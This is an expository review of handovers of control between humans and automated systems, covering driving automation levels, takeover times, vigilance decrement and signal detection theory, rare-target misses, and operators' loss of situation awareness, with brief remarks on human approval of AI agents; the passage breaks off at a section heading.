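# Handing over control between humans and AI systems: the limits on each side that make it unsafe

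## What a handover of control is and what it needs

A handover is a transfer of control between a person and a machine, in either direction. A driver hands over control by switching on an automated driving feature, a pilot by engaging the autopilot, and a programmer by letting a software agent edit files and run commands. A handover in which the human resumes control is called a takeover. Control here means performing the task from moment to moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of automated driving, discourages using the word "control" because it has so many other technical and legal meanings.

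### A takeover on a motorway

SAE International's standard gives an example of a takeover. A car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam when it reaches a crash scene that its software cannot get past. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who steers around the wreckage. The example includes no times, so suppose that the car is moving at 60 km/h and that the software can keep driving safely for eight more seconds.

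At zero seconds, the car's software detects cones and stationary vehicles across the lane. A tone sounds, a message lights up on the dashboard and the car begins to slow. The driver has been watching a video and takes about a second to look up. Over the next second and a half, she drops the phone, reaches for the wheel and takes in the brake lights, the blocked lane and a police officer waving traffic to the left. At 2.7 seconds she turns the wheel. She has a little over five seconds left to check the mirror, find a gap and change lane before the car reaches the point where the software can no longer handle the situation.

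The tone and the message are the takeover request. The eight seconds are the time budget, the 2.7 seconds are the takeover time, and the remaining 5.3 seconds are the takeover buffer. This takeover time is close to the average that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites for published experiments. The paper measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually take to be turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of its travel. Putting hands on the wheel does not count, because reaching for it is close to a reflex and takes about the same time whatever the situation, so it reveals little about whether the driver has understood what is happening.

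### What the levels of automation ask of the driver

The software could not handle the crash scene because the scene was outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature. These may include the type of road, the speed, the weather and how visible the lane markings are. The level of automation is separate from the domain and describes how the system and the person divide the work within it.

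At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system when necessary. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving, and the person may look away until a takeover request comes. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures and any departure from the conditions it was designed for, so nobody has to respond.

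Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the car does when the driver ignores the tone. A Level 4 car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stable stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder. A Level 3 car may manage this where the shoulder is clear but fail where there is none, and some cars then stop in their lane. Under the standard, a Level 3 system should keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, but no exact figure is given.

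SAE International expects a Level 3 user to be receptive but not to monitor anything. It explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. Its standard also treats levels as statements of the manufacturer's intention, which no test can establish. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still, by definition, the "fallback-ready user". The level therefore describes what the design requires of a person, not whether people can do it.

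### Three conditions for a safe takeover

For a takeover to be safe, the machine must detect in time that it needs help, the human must be able to respond in time, and the two must agree on who is in control.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe the ideal machine as one that recognises its own limitations as its surroundings change and informs the human early enough. This requires judging which problems call for a handover. In another of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 feature that depends on lane markings uses its map and the car in front to bridge a short stretch of worn paint, and asks the driver to take over only when the markings stay hidden for longer. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed gaining time by simulating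 the car's intended decisions in advance. Their software would flag situations it could not handle reliably, then either warn the driver early or find a course that needed no handover. The paper presents a design and a plan for an experiment, but no results.

If the system doesn't detect a problem, it won't ask the driver to take over. Merat and Louw describe their own simulator experiment, in which the automation stopped without warning. Each participant drove twice. In one drive they watched the road and read the words on overhead signs; in the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the screen task, drivers left their lane more often after the failure and took longer to resume control. Neither drive had a warning, so the difference measures the effect of looking away from the road, which Level 3 permits.

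Confusion about who is in control is most likely where control changes hands often. Merat and Louw imagine a car that operates at Level 4 in a few areas, at Level 3 in some and at Level 2 in most. The driver's duties change at each boundary between areas, and an overnight software update can move the boundaries.

Most of the known limits on humans and machines threaten one of these conditions more than the others.

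| Limit | Condition it mainly threatens |
|---|---|
| Poor calibration: the system's stated confidence does not match how often it is right | The machine detects in time that it needs help |
| Out-of-distribution input: a situation unlike the data that engineers trained the system on | The machine detects in time that it needs help |
| Failure to escalate: the system acts on its own answer when it should pass the decision to a human | The machine detects in time that it needs help |
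| Vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare signals as a period of watching goes on | The human is able to respond in time |
| Loss of situation awareness: the operator is out of the loop and no longer follows what the machine is doing | The human is able to respond in time |
| Takeover time that uses up the time budget | The human is able to respond in time |
| Skill loss through lack of practice | The human is able to respond in time |
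| Overreliance: people trust the machine beyond its reliability and check it too little | The human is able to respond in time |
| Mode confusion: the machine is in one mode and the human believes it is in another | Both agree on who is in control |

### Control passing to the machine

The motorway trip began with a handover in the other direction, when the driver switched the feature on. At Level 3 the driver decides whether to engage the system, and the system should refuse to engage outside the conditions it was designed for. Sometimes the machine takes control without being asked. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of emergency braking, which overrides the driver when there is no time for consent.

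*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the human outranks the machine. The machine can take over from the human only if both agree, but the human can take over from the machine without its agreement. An attentive human, who is more inclined to step in, is likely to do so for a smaller gain than an inattentive one. However, Merat and Louw ask whether a car that is driving well should yield to an impaired driver who demands the wheel.

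Handovers occur in traded control, where human and machine do the same task at different times. In shared control they do it at the same time, for instance when both apply force to the steering wheel. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about which is better for cars. One argues that sharing keeps the driver involved and able to catch errors, another that trading is the more promising way to make roads safer. They agree that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones.

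### Monitor, fallback and approver

People who work with automation can have different roles. A monitor, such as a Level 2 driver or a pilot watching an autopilot fly, must notice failures unaided. A fallback, such as a Level 3 user, waits for the system to request a takeover. An approver accepts or rejects what the machine proposes, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis or a programmer does when a coding agent requests permission to delete a directory.

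The main difficulties for a person monitoring a system are the long uneventful watch and the trust that builds up while nothing goes wrong. A person acting as a fallback hardly needs to watch, and their difficulty comes in the seconds after a request, when they have to understand the scene and perhaps use a skill they haven't practised recently. The roles overlap in practice. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to react to a burst tyre without any alert, since the pull on the car is obvious, but not to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

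Approvers are the most common of the three in software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents, which are software systems that use AI models to take actions, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats this role as a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step.

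Rules for when an agent must ask for human approval differ in how much they rely on the agent's own judgment. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the agent asks for approval in specified risk scenarios, however competent it judges itself to be. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it needs an approver only when it meets a blocker that it cannot resolve. This rule depends on the agent detecting that it is stuck, so an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. The approver usually has time to consider a request, but has to judge someone else's work repeatedly without starting to approve it automatically. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) points out that people already tend to favour an AI system's output and fail to question it.

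### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why it is hard to monitor automation and take over from it in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers see operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

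People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer has the job because it can make decisions faster and with more information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

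Taking over requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. After months of monitoring, an operator who once adjusted a process smoothly may make it oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, since people best retrieve what they use often. The operator also does not have the plant's current state in mind. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The eight seconds in the motorway example are very short by comparison. Because the takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, it also demands more skill than usual from an operator who now has less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training, and that simulators cannot prepare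 operators for faults nobody has thought of.

This argument rests on many small findings, some better supported than others. De Winter and colleagues describe the evidence on skill loss as scarce and so far correlational, because a proper test would have to keep some people away from automation for a long period. They also report a 1958 laboratory study in which people who returned to a tracking task after one to two years performed worse for about the first fifteen minutes. Other work found that such skills last well. People forget procedures faster. Even a fifteen-minute decline matters to a driver who has only seconds to take over. De Winter and colleagues add that automation sometimes improves a driver's awareness of the road, if the driver has a reason to stay attentive.

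Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems were still unresolved. Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, and linked its argument to accidents that happened after it was published.

### Why learned systems make detection harder

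Bainbridge wrote about machines whose rules engineers had written by hand. Engineers can list many of the conditions in which such a rule will not work, such as a dead radar sensor or a speed above the permitted maximum, and attach an alarm to each. They build a learned component by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a great many examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and nobody can list all the inputs on which it will fail. Given a scene unlike any in its training data, the model still returns an answer, and may attach high confidence to it.

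Sellen and Horvitz extend Bainbridge's concerns to AI assistants and add that today's models are complex and probabilistic, and produce plausible output that is sometimes false. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a fluent wrong answer is hard to notice. The difference from hand-written systems is one of degree, since those also meet situations that their designers did not foresee. But with a learned system the unforeseen case is the normal worry, so requests for help have to be triggered by the machine's own estimate of its reliability instead of a list of fault conditions. If that estimate is poorly calibrated, the request may never be made.

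### What different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory and simulator experiments on these limits let researchers change one thing and hold the rest steady, so they can tell what caused a difference. But nobody in a simulator is at risk of a real crash, and the times measured there may not carry over to the road. Using manufacturers' reports on real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure for published experiments. Pooling many experiments gives a steadier average, but it may combine studies that started and stopped the clock at different moments. An average also hides the slow responders, for whom the time budget matters most.

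Accident reports reconstruct what people did when lives were at stake. Because investigators see only cases that ended badly, the reports can show how a failure happens but not how often. Records of systems in everyday use also include uneventful cases, often in large numbers, but they rarely show why people acted as they did. For example, a user who approves nearly every action may be careless, or may have an agent that is nearly always right.

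On the machine's side, benchmark tests use questions whose answers the testers already know, so they can count the errors that an AI model failed to escalate. Real work may look little like the test. A mathematical result covers every system that meets its assumptions, but showing that a particular product meets them takes separate evidence. Models that combine human and machine limits can work out consequences that no single experiment could reach, such as what happens when a takeover request comes late and the driver reacts slowly, but their accuracy depends on the numbers that researchers put into them.

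## Laboratory experiments on sustained watching

The half-hour limit on attentive watching that Bainbridge cited goes back to a wartime problem. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searched radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

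### Mackworth's clock test

In a test that Mackworth published in 1948, a volunteer watched a blank clock face on which a single pointer made a small jump every second. About a dozen times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far and the volunteer had to respond. The session lasted two hours.

Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the military uses of this research. Hundreds of later experiments have reproduced this vigilance decrement. In most, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Bainbridge's half hour is therefore roughly when the decline ends. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

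Watchers do worse when ordinary events, such as the pointer's single jumps, come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They do better when signals are stronger, and when signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In one experiment with sounds, turning up the volume halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. Mackworth found that shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped.

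### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher who doesn't respond to a signal may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed something and judged it too doubtful to report. Many experiments record only the share of signals that people report, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. Researchers can separate them with signal detection theory, which also uses how often people report a signal when there was none.

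In this theory, signals and ordinary events both give the watcher some evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more on average, but the amount varies, so some ordinary events look more like signals than some signals do. The watcher sets a cutoff and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. A signal above the cutoff is a hit, a signal below it is a miss, and an ordinary event above it is a false alarm.

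A watcher's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from ordinary events. The watcher's criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 5% becomes −1.64. A positive c means the watcher is biased towards reporting nothing.

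A hypothetical watcher starts by detecting 85% of signals and raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary events. Sensitivity is 1.04 − (−1.64) = 2.68, and the criterion is −½ (1.04 − 1.64) = 0.30. Half an hour later, the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Sensitivity has fallen only slightly, to 2.58, but the criterion has risen to 0.76. The watcher can see signals almost as well as before but misses twice as many, mainly because they now require more evidence before reporting one. If sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had stayed the same, the same drop in hits would have come with more false alarms.

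| Invented watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Later, less able to see | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |

A watcher who becomes more reluctant to report signals can make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 events are signals. At first the watcher misses 15 signals and raises 95 false alarms, for a total of 110 mistakes. Later the watcher misses 30 signals and raises 38 false alarms, for a total of 68. Anyone who wanted to be right as often as possible would make this change after learning how rare the signals were, but missing a submarine is far worse than raising a false alarm.

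The remedy depends on whether the watcher has become less willing to report signals or less able to see them. Supervisors can make a reluctant watcher report more by telling them about their misses, or by adding artificial signals so that signals seem less rare, but false alarms will also increase. The National Academies describe several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals detected more in a later test, whatever its signal rate. For a watcher who has become less able to see signals, encouragement to report mostly adds false alarms. That watcher needs a clearer display, a slower stream of events or a replacement.

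### Rival explanations of the decline

The oldest account is that watching is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. A competing account is that the supply stays constant but self-control weakens, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Both predict a loss of sensitivity. A third account, the shifting criterion, is that people learn how rare the signals are and become reluctant to report them.

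The National Academies' chapter favours the third for most tasks. Many experiments found that false alarms fell along with hits while sensitivity did not fall. Sensitivity seemed to fall only in extremely demanding conditions, with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory.

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) pointed out a weakness in much of the evidence on either side. Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start, so the false alarm rate can barely fall. Researchers then see only the drop in hits, which fits both explanations. Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed a better task but reported no new data.

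In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants classified every image in a stream as short or long. 90% of the images stayed up for 1.64 seconds and 10% for 2.04 seconds. Because every image required a response, lapses of attention appeared as missing responses, whereas in a normal vigilance task they can look the same as a judgement that there was no signal. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion rose and sensitivity did not measurably change. Missing responses also became more common, but they did not drive the shift. This is good evidence that people became more reluctant to report a signal in this one task, though it has so far been presented as a conference poster. The participants were also pressing buttons constantly, which is unlike sitting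 for an hour with nothing to do.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, treat lapses of attention as a separate cause. During a lapse, people guess without regard to what is on the screen. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are not enough to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses separately. Researchers can instead vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people say "yes" at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity flattens it, and lapses and guesses change the height of its two ends. Studies that used this method found that a more cautious criterion accounted for most of the fall in detection. Lapses and changes in guessing were also common, and losses of sensitivity were less common.

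Their own experiment produced almost no decrement. Every 1.5 seconds, participants judged whether a column of four three-digit readings came from a "signal" set with a different average. Between the first and last four minutes, they lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but their estimates of the average became more precise, and the changes partly cancelled out. The experiment was short and used numbers, whereas most vigilance tasks use sights or sounds, but it shows that watchers can improve with practice while their attention worsens.

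In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) make the strongest claim about human limits, that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. They argue that attention pulses several times a second, that microsleeps become more common as a task goes on, and that people must briefly turn away from a task to refresh their memory of its goal. They consider apparent counterexamples, including US Army Rangers, Buddhist monks, people absorbed in an activity and users of the stimulant modafinil, and argue that these people manage their attention unusually well but still show lapses when researchers look closely.

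This argument supports less than it seems to. Gaps in attention do not imply that detection must get worse over time, and a gap of a fraction of a second hardly matters to someone watching for a lorry that stays in view for five seconds. The reply that exceptional performers merely manage their attention is also hard to test, because it fits almost any result short of perfection. Sharpe has since softened the position. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, call the existence of a hard limit an open empirical question and suggest that the distinction between hard and soft limits may be too crude. They add that caffeine and modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement without removing it.

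### Watching an automated system

In these tasks the signal was a feature of the display. People who monitor automation look for the machine's mistakes, and their expectations of the machine affect how hard they look. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant-reliability automation were much worse at detecting its failures than people using the other kind, which the researchers called complacency. This happened only when participants had other tasks as well. Those who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that people missed failures more because they trusted the system and moved their attention to other work than because their attention ran out.

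Real failures are rarer than the ones in that experiment, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study in 1996 with only one failure in each half-hour session. People who were also doing other tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. The design is realistic, but it yields only one result per person, which is whether they noticed the failure. Researchers can use such data to compare groups but not to estimate an individual's sensitivity or criterion.

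*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) extended this research to driving. In a simulated Level 2 car, 22 young adults spent 40 minutes watching for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The automation could not detect these vehicles. According to a summary from the researchers' professional society, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also tended to react more slowly, and they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

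The team then repeated the experiment with 60 drivers and varied how demanding the watching was. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog. Every two or four seconds it passed a stopped vehicle, which was in view for about a third of a second. About one in twenty of these vehicles stuck out 38 cm into the lane. Hits fell, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second, and false alarms fell too. The criterion rose and sensitivity fell. The drop in sensitivity fits the view that fast, difficult tasks cause a real loss of sensitivity over time. DeLucia concluded in Rice University's 2019 announcement that the difficulty of monitoring over time extends to watching an automated car.

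The practice drive contained hazards at nearly twice the rate of the main drive, so participants may have started out too ready to report them. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain the rise in the criterion, but it would not explain the fall in sensitivity. Gyles and colleagues warn that the usual measures of sensitivity are inaccurate when people guess during lapses, so lapses may account for some of the apparent loss. At the faster rate, a dangerous vehicle appeared about every 38 seconds. On real roads, hazards that automation cannot handle are far less frequent and stay in view longer.

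The researchers concluded that watching overloads drivers. Participants detected fewer hazards when the task was harder. But if hard watching drains attention, performance should also have fallen faster in the harder conditions, and the differences in the rate of decline were too small to be reliable. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe the opposite problem, in which the driver has so little to do that the mind drifts. A manufacturer would need to know which is right before deciding whether to give drivers more or less to do. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study that compared manual with partly automated driving, found no overall effect of time on how fast people responded to hazards. Response times stayed about the same in manual driving and slowed slightly over time under partial automation, a much smaller effect than Greenlee's.

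Participants in Greenlee's larger experiment had given up their phones and watches. Unlike the distracted drivers in some fatal crashes, they were doing what a Level 2 driver should do, but they still missed more hazards as time went on.

### Targets that almost never appear

Making targets rarer causes people to miss more of them, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one display in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%, and they decided much more quickly that no tool was there.

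Targets are often even rarer in real searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the proportion of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. In a baggage-search game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. How often each kind of target appears may therefore matter more than how often targets appear overall. A machine that fails quite often in familiar ways may still have a rare kind of failure that its monitor is very unlikely to spot.

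Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many of these misses are response errors made in haste. Most of the misses went away once people could correct a response they had just made. This explains the laboratory result better than it explains misses in the field. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as stubborn. A researcher writing in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* guessed that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses, and doubted that willpower helps much. Later experiments are somewhat more encouraging about effort, as the title *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) indicates.

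The explanations for missing rare targets are the same as for the vigilance decrement. Early work attributed the misses to a shift in criterion, with people becoming more inclined to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from June 2026, proposes instead that people disengage more often when targets are rare and miss the ones that appear during those lapses. If so, adding artificial targets could help both by changing what people expect and by keeping them engaged.

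If someone checking a machine's output performed as Wolfe's participants did, they would miss a larger share of a good machine's errors than of a bad one's. Of 1,000 outputs, a bad machine might get 500 wrong, and the checker would miss 35 of the errors. A good machine might get 10 wrong, and the checker would miss 3. The good machine is still much safer, but the checker catches only 70% of its errors, compared with 93% of the bad machine's. A company that measured its checkers on a test full of errors would therefore overestimate the share they catch in use. Programmers who approve a coding agent's requests are in a similar position, and they too look less closely as requests accumulate.

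### A machine that quietly gets worse

Watchers may also need to notice when a machine becomes slightly less reliable, though no alarm or single mistake reveals the change. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. In each one, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials, and then worked through 100 more. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and either stayed there or lost 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a "Failure" button once they judged that it had become permanently less reliable.

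The researchers calculated how large a loss had to be before half of the participants would report it. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After 20 trials, it was 18 and 16 points. The 20-trial figures are extrapolations, since no aid lost more than 10 points, but hardly anyone noticed even the largest loss within 20 trials.

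It would be easy to conclude that people watch a less reliable aid more closely. Signal detection theory suggests otherwise, because Tan and colleagues also included scenarios with no loss at all. Their fitted curves give the chance that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end of 100 trials:

| Loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
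| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the weaker aid, nearly a third of people reported a failure that had not happened. For a loss of 5 points, these figures give a sensitivity of about 1.0 with the weaker aid and 1.5 with the better one. People whose aid had started at 90% were better at telling a real loss from no loss, but more reluctant to report one. This would be expected if experience with a reliable machine leads people to attribute its early mistakes to chance.

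Some of the difficulty comes from chance rather than attention. If mistakes come at random, an aid that is 90% accurate makes about 10 in 100 trials and one that is 85% accurate makes about 15, but chance alone moves such counts by about three in either direction. In 20 trials the expected difference is two mistakes against three, which nobody could reliably detect by watching. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise the aid's recent record. These would help with the arithmetic if someone still checks the answers, as the participants here did every time, but people who use an aid at work often learn of its mistakes late or never.

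### Whether the decline carries over to real work

The psychologist Peter Hancock and others argue that the vigilance decrement is largely due to the artificial displays that experimenters use. In 2014 Hancock, Szalma and others had people search from a viewpoint that moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their detection stayed steady. The National Academies describe supporting experiments from the 1960s, in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline. In another experiment, people who had practised over several hundred trials until detection became automatic kept up their performance throughout. Steady performance can still be poor, however, and the people watching many sources missed a good many signals from beginning to end.

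Sharpe and colleagues accept that experience, feedback and task structure affect the size of the decrement, and that skilled operators can partly compensate for it, but they maintain that it persists. They cite a review of occupational studies that found performance worsening within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. Among lifeguards, experience and the number of swimmers changed the size of the decline but never removed it. Their claim that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance reads too much into partial eta squared, a share calculated after excluding variation due to other causes.

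Mackworth began his experiments because airmen were already missing submarines, so the decline in detection is probably not just a product of the laboratory. It is less certain how much the decline affects drivers. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and those that researchers had used to study vigilance in drivers. Detection still fell in Greenlee's simulated car, which moved through a realistic scene, but the task had the fast stream of brief events that makes a decline most likely.

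Countermeasures exist for many jobs. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies and found 18 kinds of countermeasure. The easiest to sustain in practice seemed to be sleep and breaks; food, drink or stimulants; meditation; and changes of task. A control room can rotate its staff and tell them what they missed, but a Level 2 driver has no one to take over and rarely learns of a missed hazard, because it usually has no consequences. Automation failures are also too rare for the driver to get much practice at spotting them. In these respects the driver is closer to Mackworth's volunteers than to an air traffic controller, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to driving than to most skilled work.

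## Experiments on operators who return to control

People in the vigilance experiments only had to notice that something was wrong, but an operator who takes over must also understand the problem and respond to it. To study this, researchers let a machine run a simulated task, make it fail, and compare how well people who were watching cope with how well people who were doing more of the task themselves cope. The watchers usually recover more slowly. Researchers still dispute why, and whether trained professionals are affected as much as students.

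### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, gave the standard account of what the returning operator lacks, which is situation awareness. The model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. (These are separate from the levels of driving automation.) De Winter and colleagues illustrate Endsley's levels with a parked sports car. An approaching driver sees that the car's front wheel points outwards, realises that it may be about to pull out, and foresees having to brake.

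*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) applies the model to an air traffic controller, who might perceive two aircraft at the same height, understand that their paths cross, and project that they will pass too close in two minutes. The paper calls projection "the hallmark of a skilled expert". It also describes a loop in which the controller's decision leads to an action that changes the situation, giving the controller something new to perceive. Automation that takes over the action breaks this loop.

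Endsley also devised the best-known way of measuring situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions from memory, such as which valve is open, whether the pressure is too high for the current step, and which limit it will reach first. The computer records the true state, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong before restarting the simulation. Separate scores for the three levels show whether people missed the facts or failed to make sense of them.

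SAGAT tests memory as well as awareness. A controller who knows where to find an aircraft's height on the screen may not bother to memorise it, and would do badly with the screens blank. The pauses also interrupt the work, and traffic on a real motorway can't be paused. For real environments, de Winter and colleagues list eye tracking and the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the operator answers questions while the work continues. Other researchers ask operators to rate their own awareness, or infer a lack of it from the operators' mistakes. Experiments that report "situation awareness" may therefore have measured rather different things.

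### How a watcher falls out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process that the machine controls. This has several causes, which tend to occur together.

People who monitor a machine check the process less often than people who control it by hand. Suppose a worker adjusting a tank's level by hand checks the gauge every ten seconds, while one supervising an automatic controller checks it every three minutes. If a leak starts just after the supervisor checks, their information may be almost three minutes old when the controller hands back control. Trust in the machine makes this worse. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which operators who more often followed the computer's wrong advice were also less likely to check the raw sensor data.

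An operator can check the readings often enough and still not understand them. Choosing an action requires relating the readings to one another and to a goal, but a person who only has to confirm that all is well can look at them without doing this. Memory research has also long found that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

The operator's mental model, their idea of how the system behaves and what state it is in, also goes out of date. Someone who last thought hard about the process an hour ago may take over believing it is still in the state it was in then. The machine may also remove the cues that would correct this. An automatic controller that opens a valve further and further to offset a leak keeps the level normal, so the gauge shows no sign of trouble until the valve is fully open. The operator then has to diagnose the leak and deal with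 it at once. De Winter and colleagues note that even a minor incident can set off dozens of alarms.

In Merat and Louw's simulator experiment, the automation stopped without warning. Drivers who had been doing a task on a screen near the gear lever moved their eyes more erratically after the failure, presumably because they were searching both the road and the dashboard for an explanation. Merat and Louw suggest that the longer a machine has been performing a function, the less authority a person should have to take it back. That would be hard to reconcile with a design that relies on the human as the last resort.

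### A navigation aid that failed

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment testing whether loss of awareness was linked to slow recovery. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. There were five levels of help. At the lowest, the person decided everything. At the next three, the program recommended an option, acted if the person consented, or acted unless the person vetoed it. At the highest, it decided alone. Then the program failed and participants had to decide without it.

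After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and scored lower on situation awareness. They could report the facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, so they hadn't simply stopped looking, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Giving people more control over the decisions reduced the loss. Reported workload didn't differ reliably between levels of automation, so participants had no obvious sense that they had done less.

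In a follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a more demanding control task at many levels of automation, with several failures. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best in normal operation but recovered more slowly when it failed. When the computer chose the actions, situation awareness was higher and workload lower. Automation can free attention for understanding the situation, but whether people use it that way depends on what else they have to do.

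### What eighteen experiments found together

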